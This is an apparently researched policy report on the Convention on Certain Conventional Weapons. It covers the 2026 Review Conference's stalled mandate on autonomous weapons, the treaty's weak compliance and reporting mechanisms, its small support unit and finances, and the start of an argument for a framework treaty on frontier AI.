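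Its main target was the European Union, which is not a party but has attended as an observer since 1995. All 27 EU members are parties. The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine, and a Russian representative complained that it had "continued to abuse its status". Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, set out Russia's conditions:

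- Observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day.
- They would have to speak "in a non-politicised manner".
- If any party reported a breach, the whole segment would stop.

Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, said this amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation could override the conference president. The United Kingdom said that moving observers to the end of the day implied they had "nothing to add". The United States and Panama also objected to the conditions, which put the United States and Russia on opposite sides in this dispute.

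Russia had already used the same demand on 12 and 13 November to stall the annual meetings on explosive remnants of war and on mines. Both ended without adopting an agenda. After a similar dispute in 2024, the parties' 2025 meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute disrupted the opening day of the Review Conference. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they kept meeting and worked on the mandate for autonomous weapons behind closed doors. Without adopted rules, only past practice required them to decide by consensus, but they still did so.

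### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The starting text came from Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees. On 23 October he proposed that states negotiate a protocol, with 15 days of meetings in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the draft in 2027, after 25 days of talks. They argued that delegates should settle the remaining differences while negotiating instead of discussing them again.

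According to Løvold, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that backed a binding protocol or were open to one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A state that is open to a protocol has not promised to accept it, so the figure is best read as support for starting negotiations.

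Løvold followed the wording as it changed:

| When | What the group would do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", all still in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
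| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and much of this took place in private. The last line matches the final document, but the earlier steps rest largely on Løvold's account. Løvold is also the main source for the report that Russia's head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. According to Løvold, Russia objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 text, and both were gone by 3:30.

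The "framework protocol" lasted only a few hours. It would have specified and codified the humanitarian law that applied, set out measures to strengthen its implementation and developed further rules "where appropriate". Løvold wrote that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, or how it would fit under a treaty that was already a framework. One possibility was an umbrella agreement within the convention, with a few binding principles at once and detailed rules to follow. That could have given the majority a treaty and left the hardest questions for later, but Russia was refusing to negotiate one.

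The majority probably lost more when "protocol" became "instrument" than when the verb changed. UN bodies have used "elaborate" to mean negotiating a treaty. In 2019, for example, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted it five years later. But that mandate specified a convention. The Review Conference of 2021 also used "elaborate" in its mandate to the expert group, but only for "possible measures", and no treaty followed.

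### What the conference adopted

The conference ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November, a day late. The new mandate asks the expert group to draft an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will then recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

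| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the parties' annual meeting that November, and its report is due at the 2028 meeting.

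News reports differed on how much else the conference had agreed. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that the conference had adopted a final declaration, but the article appeared on Friday afternoon, about eleven hours before delegates settled the mandate. The version of the final document that the UN later posted as adopted is better evidence. 日本時事新聞, drawing on that version, reported that the parties approved the mandate and endorsed the expert group's September text. They could not agree on the preamble to the final declaration and did not formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working.

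Accounts also disagree about where Britain, France and Germany stood, and the final document does not name the objectors. In earlier papers, Britain was closer to the American approach and co-sponsored the 2024 draft articles based on existing law. France and Germany had proposed the two-tier structure in 2022, and they joined a paper on the "human element" listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. These papers deal mainly with what the rules should contain, so they do not show whether any of the three governments firmly supported or opposed a binding protocol in November 2026.

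Some headlines were hopeful, such as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described a "watered-down agreement". The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, since the group must now draft the instrument itself and not only its elements. But governments still haven't settled whether the rules should be binding, which has divided them for years. When the group decides this in 2028, it must do so by consensus.

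### Why there were no negotiations

Disagreement over definitions is the weakest explanation for the outcome. It was an obstacle in the early years. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a United States paper for the expert group's first session, proposed that delegates identify characteristics of the weapons instead of negotiating a definition. But by September 2026 the group, including Russia and the United States, had reached consensus on a working description. Earlier negotiators had also not waited for perfect definitions. In 1995, delegates were still arguing about the words "specifically designed" while they wrote the laser protocol.

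In 2026 governments still disagreed about which autonomous weapons to ban and how much human control to require, which are questions that negotiations are meant to settle. The agreed description of these weapons may even have made some governments more cautious, because it seems to cover weapons already in service, such as the Harpy, which a protocol would then affect.

The military value of the technology is a better explanation. Russia, the United States and Israel all voted against negotiations at the UN in October, and all three have strong reasons to want autonomous weapons. The American working paper also fits this explanation, because it emphasizes keeping up with technology and military practice.

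But military value doesn't explain everything. China, which also has advanced military technology, abstained in October instead of voting no. The United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, when the weapons were almost as useful to it as they are now. Russia's quarrel with the EU over Ukraine better explains why it blocked the agendas of the meetings on mines and explosive remnants, where nobody was trying to limit its use of AI.

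Nor does a weapon's value fully explain why a government would stop others from negotiating a protocol that it could simply decline.

The consensus rule allowed the two powers to block negotiations on a protocol. A two-thirds vote would have required at most 86 of the Convention's 128 parties. The campaigners' list has 98 states, so if all of them are parties, the conference could probably have opened negotiations by vote. The consensus rule is therefore the best explanation of what happened in Geneva, but it does not explain why the two powers objected, and a vote would not have made them accept the resulting treaty.

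The rule also allowed any supporter of a treaty to reject the 3:30 text, as about fifty states had rejected the draft protocol on cluster munitions in 2011. None did, although Stop Killer Robots had warned that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Most of the states that refused in 2011 already had a treaty of their own to protect, whereas a refusal in 2026 would have left the treaty's supporters with no mandate at all.

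### The General Assembly and a treaty elsewhere

The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the Convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

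The 163 votes were a large majority, but only two more than the 161 that, according to Stop Killer Robots, supported the 2024 resolution. The wording also made it easier to vote yes. A government that wanted only guidelines could support negotiations on an "instrument", so some of the 163 may not have wanted a treaty. The resolution still left the work with the Convention. Three weeks later, the Convention's parties could not reach consensus on negotiations.

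States that want a treaty could get around this in several ways. The least drastic is to call a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the Convention, an option that Stop Killer Robots (2026) set out in a paper before the Review Conference. This requires the agreement of 65 parties, and the campaigners' list has 98 states. Russia could not prevent the conference from being called, but once there it could still object to the agenda and then to the protocol, unless the parties were prepared to challenge the consensus rule.

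The General Assembly could instead vote to open negotiations, or a group of governments could start them outside the UN, as Canada did with mines and Norway with cluster munitions. Just before the Review Conference, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process based on those two examples. According to Løvold, she told Norwegian radio that it would be very surprising if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits inside the Convention.

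In its 2024 submission, the United States argued that the talks should stay with the expert group because the group's delegations routinely include people with military, technical and legal experience. This is a fair point, but those people could attend talks elsewhere if their governments sent them. Japan's concern about participation is harder to answer. As 日本時事新聞 put it, a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. A treaty negotiated outside the Convention would have the same problem, and the countries that feel most threatened might be the first to stay out or leave.

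An outside process might still help if it changed what happened in Geneva, as Norway's talks on cluster munitions did in 2007. But the new mandate gives cautious governments a reason not to start a rival process before the expert group reports in 2028.

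## Compliance without verification

If the expert group's text on autonomous weapons ever becomes a protocol, its parties will have few ways to check on one another. The Convention has no verification procedures, such as inspections, and relies on states to report on themselves and consult one another.

Treaties deal with compliance in five main ways, each harder on a suspected state than the one before. The table compares the CCW with the Ottawa Treaty on mines and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons completely and has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague.

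| Method | What happens | CCW | Ottawa Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A state describes its own laws, training or stocks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consultation | States raise concerns with each other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fact-finding | Outsiders investigate a suspected breach | Only advice, at the state's own request | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection | Outsiders visit routinely, without any suspicion | No | No | Yes |
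| Sanction | Someone pays a price for a breach | National prosecutions | National prosecutions | National prosecutions and loss of treaty rights |

### Why a rule on use is hard to check

Suppose an inspector visits an air base in Arland, the invented state that has accepted Protocol III, and counts 500 napalm bombs. The inspector can't tell from the count whether Arland is complying, because the protocol lets it make and keep the bombs. Arland may lawfully drop one on an isolated fuel depot, but it would break the protocol by dropping the same bomb on a fuel depot in the middle of a town.

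To tell these attacks apart, the inspector has to reach a battlefield, which the army under investigation may control, and work out what the target was and where the civilians were. If the incendiaries came from artillery, the inspector also has to find out what precautions the commander took and whether others were feasible. Any treaty that restricts how states use a lawful technology such as AI has a similar problem.

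Sandoz thought that any verification would be "arbitrary", even under the amended protocol, because some mines remained legal. A minefield of long-lived mines, for example, is lawful only if the army fences and monitors it. By the time investigators arrive, the fence may be gone, and the army can blame shelling or thieves.

Technical rules are easier to test, since a laboratory can establish whether a detector will find a mine. But Matheson noted that Amended Protocol II does not specifically require states to destroy mines that fail its standards. Keeping an undetectable mine in a depot is therefore not a breach. Finding the same mine in a field is much better evidence of a breach, although investigators still have to establish who laid it and when. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a single undeclared chemical shell in a depot is a violation, whatever its owner meant to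 do with it.

Outsiders can often show that an army fired a particular weapon at a particular place, as researchers did for white phosphorus using photographs and video. They have more trouble establishing what the commander knew and which alternatives were available. An official body with access to military records could find out more, and governments proposed one several times.

### From 1980 to the revised mines protocol

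The first surviving proposal for a compliance procedure, cited by Mathews, was a draft article on a consultative committee of experts. It was dated 9 October 1980, the day before the conference ended. Its eight sponsors were Belgium, Canada, France, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany, and did not include the United States, the United Kingdom or the Soviet Union. The draft did not get consensus, and the Convention entered into force with no compliance procedure.

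At the First Review Conference in 1995–96, the United States and others proposed regular international reviews and fact-finding inspections for the revised mines protocol. According to Matheson, they had already softened the idea to meet objections:

- The procedure would apply only to parties that specifically accepted it.
- An inspected state could close off areas to protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the complaint.
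- It could impose further limits to respect its constitution or to protect military operations in progress.
- When it restricted the inspectors, it would have to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way.

Non-aligned governments refused to consider this proposal. The protocol was about to cover civil wars, and they did not want foreign inspectors examining an army's operations while it was fighting rebels. This was a real concern, but the proposal already fully addressed it by allowing governments to decline the procedure.

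The delegates put the measures they did agree on in two articles of Amended Protocol II. Article 13 provides for an annual conference where the parties consult on how the protocol is working. It also provides for annual reports from each party on matters such as military training, technical requirements and legislation. The United Nations' *Draft final document* (2025) shows that the conference was still meeting annually in November 2025.

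Under Article 14, each party must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations, and must issue military instructions and train its troops. It must also provide criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of the protocol. The parties undertake to consult each other, directly or through the UN Secretary-General, about problems with the protocol's meaning or application.

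The duty to punish is limited. An officer who lays undetectable mines breaks the protocol, but if the mines maim only enemy soldiers, Article 14 does not specifically require his government to make that a crime. A government may also be slow to prosecute an officer for following its orders.

Articles 13 and 14 applied only to mines, booby-traps and similar devices. Parties to the other protocols had no equivalent duties, since delegates had dropped the proposal for consultations on blinding lasers. Protocol V later got its own provisions for consultation and national reporting.

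### The proposals of 2001

The United States raised the subject again at the first annual conference on the amended mines protocol, in December 1999. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Wants Strengthened CCW Landmines Protocol* reported little reaction. A year later the United States submitted a formal text, its *Compliance annex* (2000). It would have let any party ask the United Nations to convene a "Compliance Meeting", according to International Information Programs, a US government news service.

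France circulated an informal paper on compliance in April 2001, and the European Union and South Africa made proposals later in the year. Maresca described the main differences:

| Proposal | Weapons covered | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mines, booby-traps and similar devices | Compliance meetings and fact-finding missions |
| European Union | All protocols, present and future | More frequent meetings, with fact-finding missions if necessary |
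| South Africa | All protocols | Regular meetings, annual reports and national measures against violations |

None of them got the consensus needed to open negotiations. Many states wanted some kind of mechanism, but not all were willing to work on it then. The Review Conference asked an Indian ambassador, Rakesh Sood, to consult governments and report back.

The European Union's *Compliance in the CCW context* (2003) asked whether a committee of experts should need the suspected state's agreement before investigating. The United Nations' *Compliance* (2005), a paper by the chair of the talks, proposed that states give this agreement in advance by declaring that they accepted a Compliance Committee, which would begin work once twenty states had done so.

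A party could bring its own difficulties to the committee or complain about another state that had accepted it. The committee could inquire into alleged grave breaches, draw up an action plan with the state concerned, or issue a formal statement of concern. If its members could not reach consensus, they would decide by a two-thirds vote, so a suspected state's allies would need more than a third of the votes to block a finding.

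This was the most developed proposal of the whole period. It did not survive the next year's negotiations.

### The 2006 mechanism, step by step

A month before the Third Review Conference, governments still disagreed about whether to amend the Convention or simply take a decision. The UN's legal counsel had apparently favoured an amendment. The conference's incoming president advised in the United Nations' *Report of the President-designate on the Issue of Compliance* (2006) that a decision would be easier to agree on.

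The Third Review Conference created a compliance mechanism by decision, which could apply to every party at once. An amendment would have had firmer legal force but would have bound only the states that ratified it, as happened with the extension to civil wars. UN Geneva's *CCW Third Review Conference Adopts Final Declaration and Agrees* (2006) announced that the mechanism covered the Convention and all its protocols.

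The United Nations' *Draft Decision on Compliance* (2006), which the incoming president presented eight days before the conference opened, sets out how it was to work:

1. Parties consult each other about any compliance concern, directly, through the Secretary-General or through other international procedures.
2. Before the parties meet, each sends the Secretary-General information on military training and public awareness, technical requirements, legislation, technical cooperation and any other relevant matters.
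3. The parties discuss the information and consider whether to do anything further.
4. Each party takes steps at home to prevent and suppress violations, including criminal penalties "where necessary", and trains its forces in the rules.
5. A party that has a concern about its own compliance can ask for help from a pool of experts.

The draft described the "other international procedures" in step 1 as "appropriate". UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism*, which summarizes the decision as adopted, describes them as "voluntary". This change removed any suggestion that a state might have to submit to a procedure it disliked. Adding "where necessary", which is not in the chair's 2005 text, also weakened step 4.

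Each party may nominate one expert to the pool for each protocol's subject. When a party asks for help, the Secretary-General consults it and chooses one or more experts. The experts send their report to that party and to the Secretary-General, who must give a copy to any other party that requests one. The party that asked for help pays the costs, unless donors do.

Now suppose Arland believes that Belmark, which has also accepted Protocol III, has dropped napalm on a town. Arland can complain to Belmark or raise the matter at the next meeting. It cannot send the experts, because a party can consult them only about its own obligations. Belmark could consult them, but it would probably pay for a report that Arland could then obtain.

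The pool of experts is what remained of the Compliance Committee after negotiators removed the provision for complaints by other states. In October the incoming president had advised that it would be impossible to broaden the experts' mandate or further restrict access to their reports. A state in breach therefore has good reason not to ask for the experts' help. UNODA's description of the pool includes no example of a request. A state might have made one privately, but there is no public evidence that the experts have ever done any work.

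The Arms Control Association wrote in its 2017 fact sheet that the Convention "spells out no formal process for resolving compliance concerns". This overlooks the 2006 decision but is close to true in practice, since there is no further step if a state rejects a complaint.

### What the parties report

The reports are the part of the mechanism that states have clearly used. *Compliance Annual Reports Analysis* (2024), by the CCW Implementation Support Unit, the UN staff who serve the Convention's meetings, counted 833 reports since 2007. On average, 38 per cent of the parties reported each year. The highest annual total was 60, in 2022. By 31 August 2024, 55 of the 126 parties (about 44 per cent) had reported for the previous year, but no more than 30 reports arrived by the annual deadline of 31 March.

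| Share of possible reports sent, 2007–2024 | Parties |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Less than half | 34 |
| Half or more, but not all | 49 |
| All | 3 |

Of the forty states that had never reported, nineteen are in Africa and eleven in Asia. All three states with perfect reporting records are in Europe. A missing report is weak evidence of a violation, because many small foreign and defence ministries have few staff to prepare reports.

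A report is not much evidence of compliance either, because it can show that an army teaches the rules but not that it follows them. In 2024, 49 of the 55 states indicated no change in their information on training, and 44 reported none in their legislation. Five kept their reports confidential. The standard headings do not cover which weapons a state fired in its last war or how it chose the targets, although a government could volunteer this under "other relevant matters".

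The disputes over procedure have also hampered consultation. The parties cut their 2025 meeting from three days to one and limited it to administrative decisions (Varella, 2025, *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*). A state accused of a breach can also use the consensus rule to obstruct the meeting where others would raise the accusation.

### One procedure for the whole Convention

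Mathews argued in 2001 that the Convention needed compliance monitoring for all its protocols if states were to take it seriously. He wanted the procedure in the parent treaty, and preferred to model it on Article 8 of the Ottawa Treaty so that governments bound by both treaties would have only one system to learn.

Article 8 of the Ottawa Treaty (the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention) goes well beyond the 2006 mechanism. If a state's answers about a suspected breach are unsatisfactory, the other parties can vote by majority to send a fact-finding mission. The mission may have up to nine experts, who can stay for two weeks and must give at least 72 hours' notice. The host can protect sensitive equipment, much as in the American proposals for the CCW. In 2014 the parties added a less confrontational body, the Committee on Cooperative Compliance (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2014).

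The case against Mathews's proposal is that the military powers would not have joined the CCW on such terms. This is plausible for 1980, because the Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection of its territory until the mid-1980s and a compulsory procedure might well have kept it out. Some of the non-aligned states that rejected inspections in 1996 were fighting insurgents and would have been the first to be inspected.

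But the United States, the strongest military power, repeatedly proposed fact-finding, which weakens the argument. All five permanent members of the Security Council, along with India and Pakistan, have also accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors routinely visit declared sites. Any party to that treaty can request a short-notice inspection of another, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote.

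Those governments accepted far more intrusive inspections than anyone proposed for the CCW, in return for the elimination of a whole class of weapon. Most of these inspections take place in factories and depots, where they do not interfere with a battle. Their experience suggests that armies object mainly to outsiders judging their operations during a war, and a restriction on use cannot be enforced without such judgments.

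The fear of losing members also cannot explain why states rejected an optional committee. A government that disliked the 2005 proposal could have stayed out of it and kept all its other rights under the Convention, but the consensus rule let it block the committee for everyone else.

The states most likely to break the rules were the least likely to accept an optional committee. It would still have given willing states a way to settle accusations against each other, and the others would have had to explain why they refused. Mathews was right that the parent treaty was the simplest place for it. The 2006 decision followed his advice to cover every protocol with one mechanism, but left out the fact-finding he had wanted.

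## Staff, money and meetings

Even a stronger compliance procedure would have needed staff to run it, and the 1980 Convention creates no secretariat, standing conference, scientific body or budget. It relies instead on the UN Secretary-General, who under Article 10 tells all states which of them have signed, ratified or left.

Under the United Nations text of Article 8, a party could request a review conference only if ten years had passed since the Convention took effect without a conference on an amendment or a new protocol. The review conference could then consider whether to let a party request another after a similar period. On the text alone, the parties might have met once a decade or not at all. The first ten years ended in December 1993, and the First Review Conference met at France's request.

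### Meetings added by decision

The parties have since built up a fairly busy calendar:

| Meeting | Basis | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Review Conference | Article 8 for the first, decisions since | Every five years |
| Meeting of the parties | Decision | November, in years without a Review Conference |
| Conference on Amended Protocol II | Article 13 of that protocol | November |
| Conference on Protocol V | Article 10 of that protocol | November |
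| Expert meetings on these two protocols | Decision | Before the November conferences |
| Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons | Decision | Ten days a year, in two sessions |

Most of these meetings continue only because the parties keep agreeing to hold them. In 2017, for example, the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties approved each of the next year's events separately, all "subject to available resources".

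The annual meetings also use borrowed rules of procedure. According to a United Nations (2009) summary record, that year's chairperson proposed using the rules of the last Review Conference and interpreting them with common sense. Delegates must confirm the borrowed rules at the start of each meeting, so any party can object before the work begins, as Russia did in 2024. A standing conference could have adopted permanent rules once, but Russia could still have objected to the agenda.

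Each meeting also needs an ambassador willing to preside. After the Eastern European states gave up their turn for the 2026 Review Conference, the Non-Aligned Movement could not present a candidate either. The United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), shows that Western states nominated the Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, on 17 June. The parties endorsed him a week later, less than five months before the conference opened.

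### Two people in Geneva

In November 2009 the parties created an Implementation Support Unit in the Geneva branch of the UN disarmament office to secure the "continuity and stability" of the professional help they received (UN Geneva 2009). According to UNODA's *CCW Implementation Support Unit*, the unit prepares documents, runs the meetings, passes messages between governments, collects national reports, promotes membership, helps parties apply the rules on request, and carries out any other tasks the parties may assign.

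The CCW Implementation Support Unit has two professional posts, both at middle grades. Other UN staff help at meetings. In 2017, four people joined the unit's two officers in the annual meeting's secretariat. The unit's *Rapport de l'Unité d'appui à l'application* (2025) covers a typical year, from September 2024 to September 2025, in which it supported two sessions of the autonomous weapons group and four informal consultations between them. It also worked on the annual and expert meetings for the two protocols, wrote to governments about joining, and pursued late payments.

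The parties set up a sponsorship programme at the Third Review Conference in 2006. It uses voluntary donations to pay for some delegates to attend meetings, including delegates from states that have not joined the convention. The Council of the European Union's *Council Joint Action 2007/528/CFSP* (2007) provided early support through the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), which also helps to run the programme.

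### How the parties pay

The UN charges each party according to the scale used for the UN budget, adjusted because some UN members are outside the Convention. A state that pays 1 per cent of the UN budget would owe the Convention roughly $14,000 a year. The smallest bill is $100. Parties must pay whether or not they attend meetings, and the UN bills states outside the Convention afterwards for the meetings they attended.

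Under financial measures the parties adopted in 2017, the full cost of a meeting must be in the account 90 days before it opens. If the money is late, the chair can propose a shorter meeting, informal sessions or less interpretation, but the parties have to approve the change.

Shortening a meeting slightly may save very little. A United Nations (2022) estimate put the cost of the expert meeting on Amended Protocol II at $33,100 for a day and a half and $33,400 for two days, so dropping the last half-day would have saved $300.

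Parties that don't pay face almost no penalty. The 2017 measures only encourage a party that is two years behind to discuss a solution with the UN's finance staff. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that far behind normally loses its vote. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so they have no vote to withdraw, and they have never made the right to block a decision depend on paying.

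### The session lost in 2017

The Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons was to hold two five-day sessions in its first year. The first was planned for April 2017, or for August if the money came late, but it was never held. On 30 May the incoming president, British ambassador Matthew Rowland, cancelled the August dates because the parties had not paid enough.

In *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed several states, but mainly Brazil, which had last paid its CCW dues in 2010. Citing a UN summary, the group reported that Brazil owed 86 per cent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties.

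Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, named a new UN accounting system as another cause. It required all the money for a meeting in advance, so the UN could no longer hold a meeting before the late payers had paid. That year's expert meetings on Protocol V and Amended Protocol II did not take place either. When the autonomous weapons group finally met in November, its chair regretted that 18 months had passed without a formal discussion.

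Brazil's debt delayed the talks in 2017 more than any opponent did, but Brazil was not trying to obstruct them. It came out in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons that same year, and in September 2025 it spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate, as Varella reported.

### Short of cash but not insolvent

The parties created a voluntary reserve fund in 2019 to cover late payments, and in 2021 they adopted a budget for several years at a time. The support unit's reports show the position since then:

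| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Billed for the year | $1,362,200 | $1,362,200 |
| Paid by 31 August | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| Still owed for the year | $128,758 | $117,469 |
| Still owed for earlier years | $173,935 | $169,049 |
| Reserve fund in September | $227,221 | $407,504 |

The 2023 figures come from the CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Report of the Implementation Support Unit* (2023). These debts are small for 128 governments, whose bills average about $10,600, but late payment can still stop a meeting. The unit's *Overview of financial situation* (2023) shows that the full funds for the November 2023 meeting arrived only in October, about two months after the 90-day deadline. The meeting went ahead because the estimates included a 5 per cent margin. The unit warned that another year of late payment would probably mean cutting back one or more meetings.

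The same presentation showed that the parties had overpaid by $2.1 million for the years 2018 to 2022, which is more than the Convention bills in a year and a half. The UN credited the money to their later bills. The Convention therefore had enough money in total, but not when it needed it. A full reserve would have solved most of the problem, but only Spain had contributed to it in the previous year. By September 2025 the reserve had reached about 72 per cent of its $562,800 target.

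The UN as a whole was also short of cash in 2025 and 2026, because member states paid their dues late or not at all. The shortage does not appear to have caused the cut in the parties' 2025 meeting from three days to one. The Convention has its own account, and the parties had paid most of that year's bill by August. According to Varella, the meeting's Ugandan president had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short, and several earlier meetings had broken down over procedure. The Convention still depends on UN staff, rooms and interpreters, so it is not fully protected from the UN's cash shortage.

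The programme issued by the United Nations (2025) had scheduled the Convention's finances and support unit for 13 November, but the parties dropped that day.

### Compared with other treaties

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 500 staff and an annual budget of around €80 million, some 250 times the CCW's staff and more than 60 times its budget. The OPCW's *Monthly Financial Situation Report as at 31 January 2024* (2024) shows €14.7 million in its general fund on that date, more than ten times what the CCW bills in a year.

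The OPCW is larger, but some of its members also pay late. OPCW (2020) was still urging members in arrears to pay or agree to a payment plan. A year before the January 2024 report, the organisation had borrowed €5 million from its own reserve. Its size gives it a financial buffer that the CCW lacks.

Most of the difference in size comes from the OPCW's inspections. There would be no reason to hire 500 people for the CCW unless its parties first agreed to inspections.

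The treaties on mines and cluster munitions are a fairer comparison, and they also have few staff and little money. The Ottawa Treaty's support unit, which is hosted by the GICHD, had roughly five staff positions in 2009 (GICHD, 2009). It depends largely on voluntary contributions, and a United Nations (2025) report named only 15 states that had contributed by the end of September that year. UNODA's *Financial status of assessed contributions pursuant to Article 14* (2025) put the cost of the cluster munitions treaty's annual meeting at $476,600, of which the parties had paid 95 per cent by August.

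A small office was enough to support the Ottawa Treaty's large programme of destroying mines because the treaty gave each government a definite task and a deadline, and campaigners published their own yearly survey of what each government had done. The CCW's small staff therefore cannot fully explain its weak results.

### Where a larger institution would help

A scientific body would probably be the most useful addition. The CCW's parties now deal with new technology mainly through agenda items and temporary expert groups. In 2017 they gave one item of a three-day meeting to how to address developments in science and technology. Eleven governments and one campaign group spoke. The parties then replaced the item with a broader one on "emerging issues" and invited papers for the following year.

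The autonomous weapons group has heard from scientists only as guests. At its first session, members of a technology panel disagreed about how fast AI would develop but agreed that a ban on autonomous weapons would be unlikely to interfere with peaceful uses of AI. Fear of such interference is one of the main objections to a treaty. A permanent panel could have examined the question in detail and updated its assessment as the technology changed, instead of leaving each government to rely on its own experts. In 2023 the support unit compiled the definitions of autonomous weapons that governments had proposed, but it had no mandate to judge them.

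More staff might do less for national reporting, because the support unit already sends reminders and the chair of the annual meeting has been responsible for encouraging reports since 2016. In 2017 the parties to Protocol V also approved a scheme of expert help with writing reports, but only 55 per cent of them reported in 2022. The figure was 60 per cent for Amended Protocol II and 46 per cent for the general reports on compliance. The higher rates under the protocols may mean that states are more likely to report when a treaty requires it than when they are only asked, although the protocols also have fewer members.

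The lack of a standing conference was a greater handicap in the early years. The Red Cross experts who recommended a laser protocol in 1991 had to wait four years for a conference. An earlier conference probably would not have adopted a protocol, since the United States still opposed one and could have blocked it.

### The Red Cross as a substitute

The ICRC did the work of a scientific committee on lasers. It had done similar work at Lucerne and Lugano before the Convention existed, and did so again on explosive remnants of war. The Convention's budget does not include any of this work.

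Relying on an outside body has disadvantages. The ICRC chooses its own subjects and cannot formally propose a protocol. It also campaigns for the rules it recommends, so a government that dislikes its findings can dismiss them as advocacy. An official panel with members from Russia, China and the United States would be harder to dismiss, but under the consensus rule those governments could also stop it from being set up or limit what it studied.

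Good preparation has not produced agreement on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States still oppose the kind of rules the ICRC has proposed.

### Small by choice

The parties could easily afford a larger institution. The United Nations' *Estimated Costs* (2025) put the support unit's staff costs for 2026 at $620,900, or less than $5,000 per party on average. Doubling the staff would cost the parties less in total than many of them spend on a single military vehicle. The main military powers already help pay for the OPCW, so they are willing to fund a large organisation when they want a treaty to do a demanding job.

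This is good evidence that the CCW is small mainly because governments wanted little from it. But a small institution can also keep a treaty weak even after some members want more from it. Each year those members still have to find a president, renew the mandates and wait for the last payments, and a determined opponent needs to disrupt only one of these steps.

More money would not have changed the outcome of the 2026 Review Conference, which the UN expected to cost $299,100. According to EconoTimes, the draft report showed that the parties had approved the autonomous weapons group's estimated costs for 2027. They still disagreed about whether the group's talks should lead to a treaty.

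## The argument for an umbrella treaty on frontier AI

Several lawyers and policy researchers want states to govern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the development of their successors) through a parent treaty with protocols added later. They usually call this design a framework convention. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI changes too fast for one fixed text.
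2. States agree on some of its risks and disagree on others.
3. A thin parent treaty will bring in the leading powers.
4. Once they have joined, they will accept stricter protocols over time.
5. States should therefore start with a framework and add protocols.

Other researchers want a single treaty with binding limits from the start. In practice, the two sides disagree about what developers should be allowed to do in the years before the first protocol takes effect.

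### Proposals for a framework

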